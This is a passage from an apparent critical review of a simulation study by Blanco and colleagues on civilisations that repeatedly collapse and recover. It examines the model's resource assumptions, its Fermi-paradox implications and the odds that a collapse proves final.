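| Ouroboros, a society that repeatedly expands and collapses | 615 years | 70 years | 215 years | 87% | 75% |
| Deus Ex Machina, a society of aggressive technological expansion | 692 years | 70 years | 242 years | 91% | 78% |

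The last column is lower than the published figures because those include the long first period, when the original stock is still intact. A 10,000-year simulation would therefore give lower duty cycles for the same societies.

The values are assumptions, as Blanco and colleagues state, and some of them predetermine the outcome. The two futures that never collapse have a depletion rate of zero and no random disasters. Living with the Land is described as a low-impact society but, oddly, uses resources faster than any other, which largely explains its poor result.

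Recovery is also automatic. The same fraction of the original stock returns after every collapse, as if coal and ore grew back during the dormant period. If each recovery instead restored that fraction of the stock from the previous cycle, the active periods would keep getting shorter, and their total length would be

S/(u(1 − q)).

The Ouroboros society would have about 950 active years in total, however much time passed between collapses. The Living with the Land society would have about 270. Whether a civilisation cycles for ever or eventually ends therefore depends on whether its resources regrow, which the study assumes rather than tests.

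Blanco and colleagues found that the rate of resource use and the share recovered after a collapse usually mattered most. They suggest that cutting consumption may be at least as important as reducing outside dangers. That ranking depends on the ranges they tested. Resource use varied from 0.1 to 2.5 units a year, and at the lower rate even the smallest stock, 400 units, would last 4,000 years. They also recommend spreading out infrastructure so that more technology survives a collapse. The advice is sensible, but their model doesn't support it, because surviving technology doesn't affect when a civilisation in the model collapses or recovers.

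The study offers frequent dormancy as one reason astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. But its lowest duty cycle, 38 percent, would cut the number detectable at any moment by a factor of only 2.6, which is small next to the uncertainty about how often technological life arises.

What the study leaves out is a chance that a civilisation never recovers, and even a small one adds up. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each collapse has a 5 percent chance of being final. The share of histories that continue after 20 collapses is

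0.95²⁰ ≈ 36 percent.

If every collapse carried the risk Rodriguez gives for a single one, 0.01 to 3 percent, between 54 and 99.8 percent would continue. But the risk could fall from one collapse to the next if people learn from earlier disasters, or rise if each recovery uses up more of the remaining scrap and coal.

| Chance that a collapse is final | Still continuing after 5 collapses | After 10 | After 20 |
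|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every time | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% at first, then a fifth lower each time | 84% | 80% | 78% |
| 5% at first, then one percentage point higher each time | 70% | 37% | 4% |

These figures assume that each recovery succeeds or fails independently. The 5 percent chance of failure might instead reflect doubt about a single fact, such as whether industry can ever restart without easily mined coal. In that case, there is a 5 percent chance that the first collapse is final and a 95 percent chance that every recovery succeeds, even over 20 collapses. Shared uncertainty of this kind makes a long series of recoveries more likely, because one failure is enough to end the series, but it also makes extinction more likely when extinction requires every group of survivors to fail.
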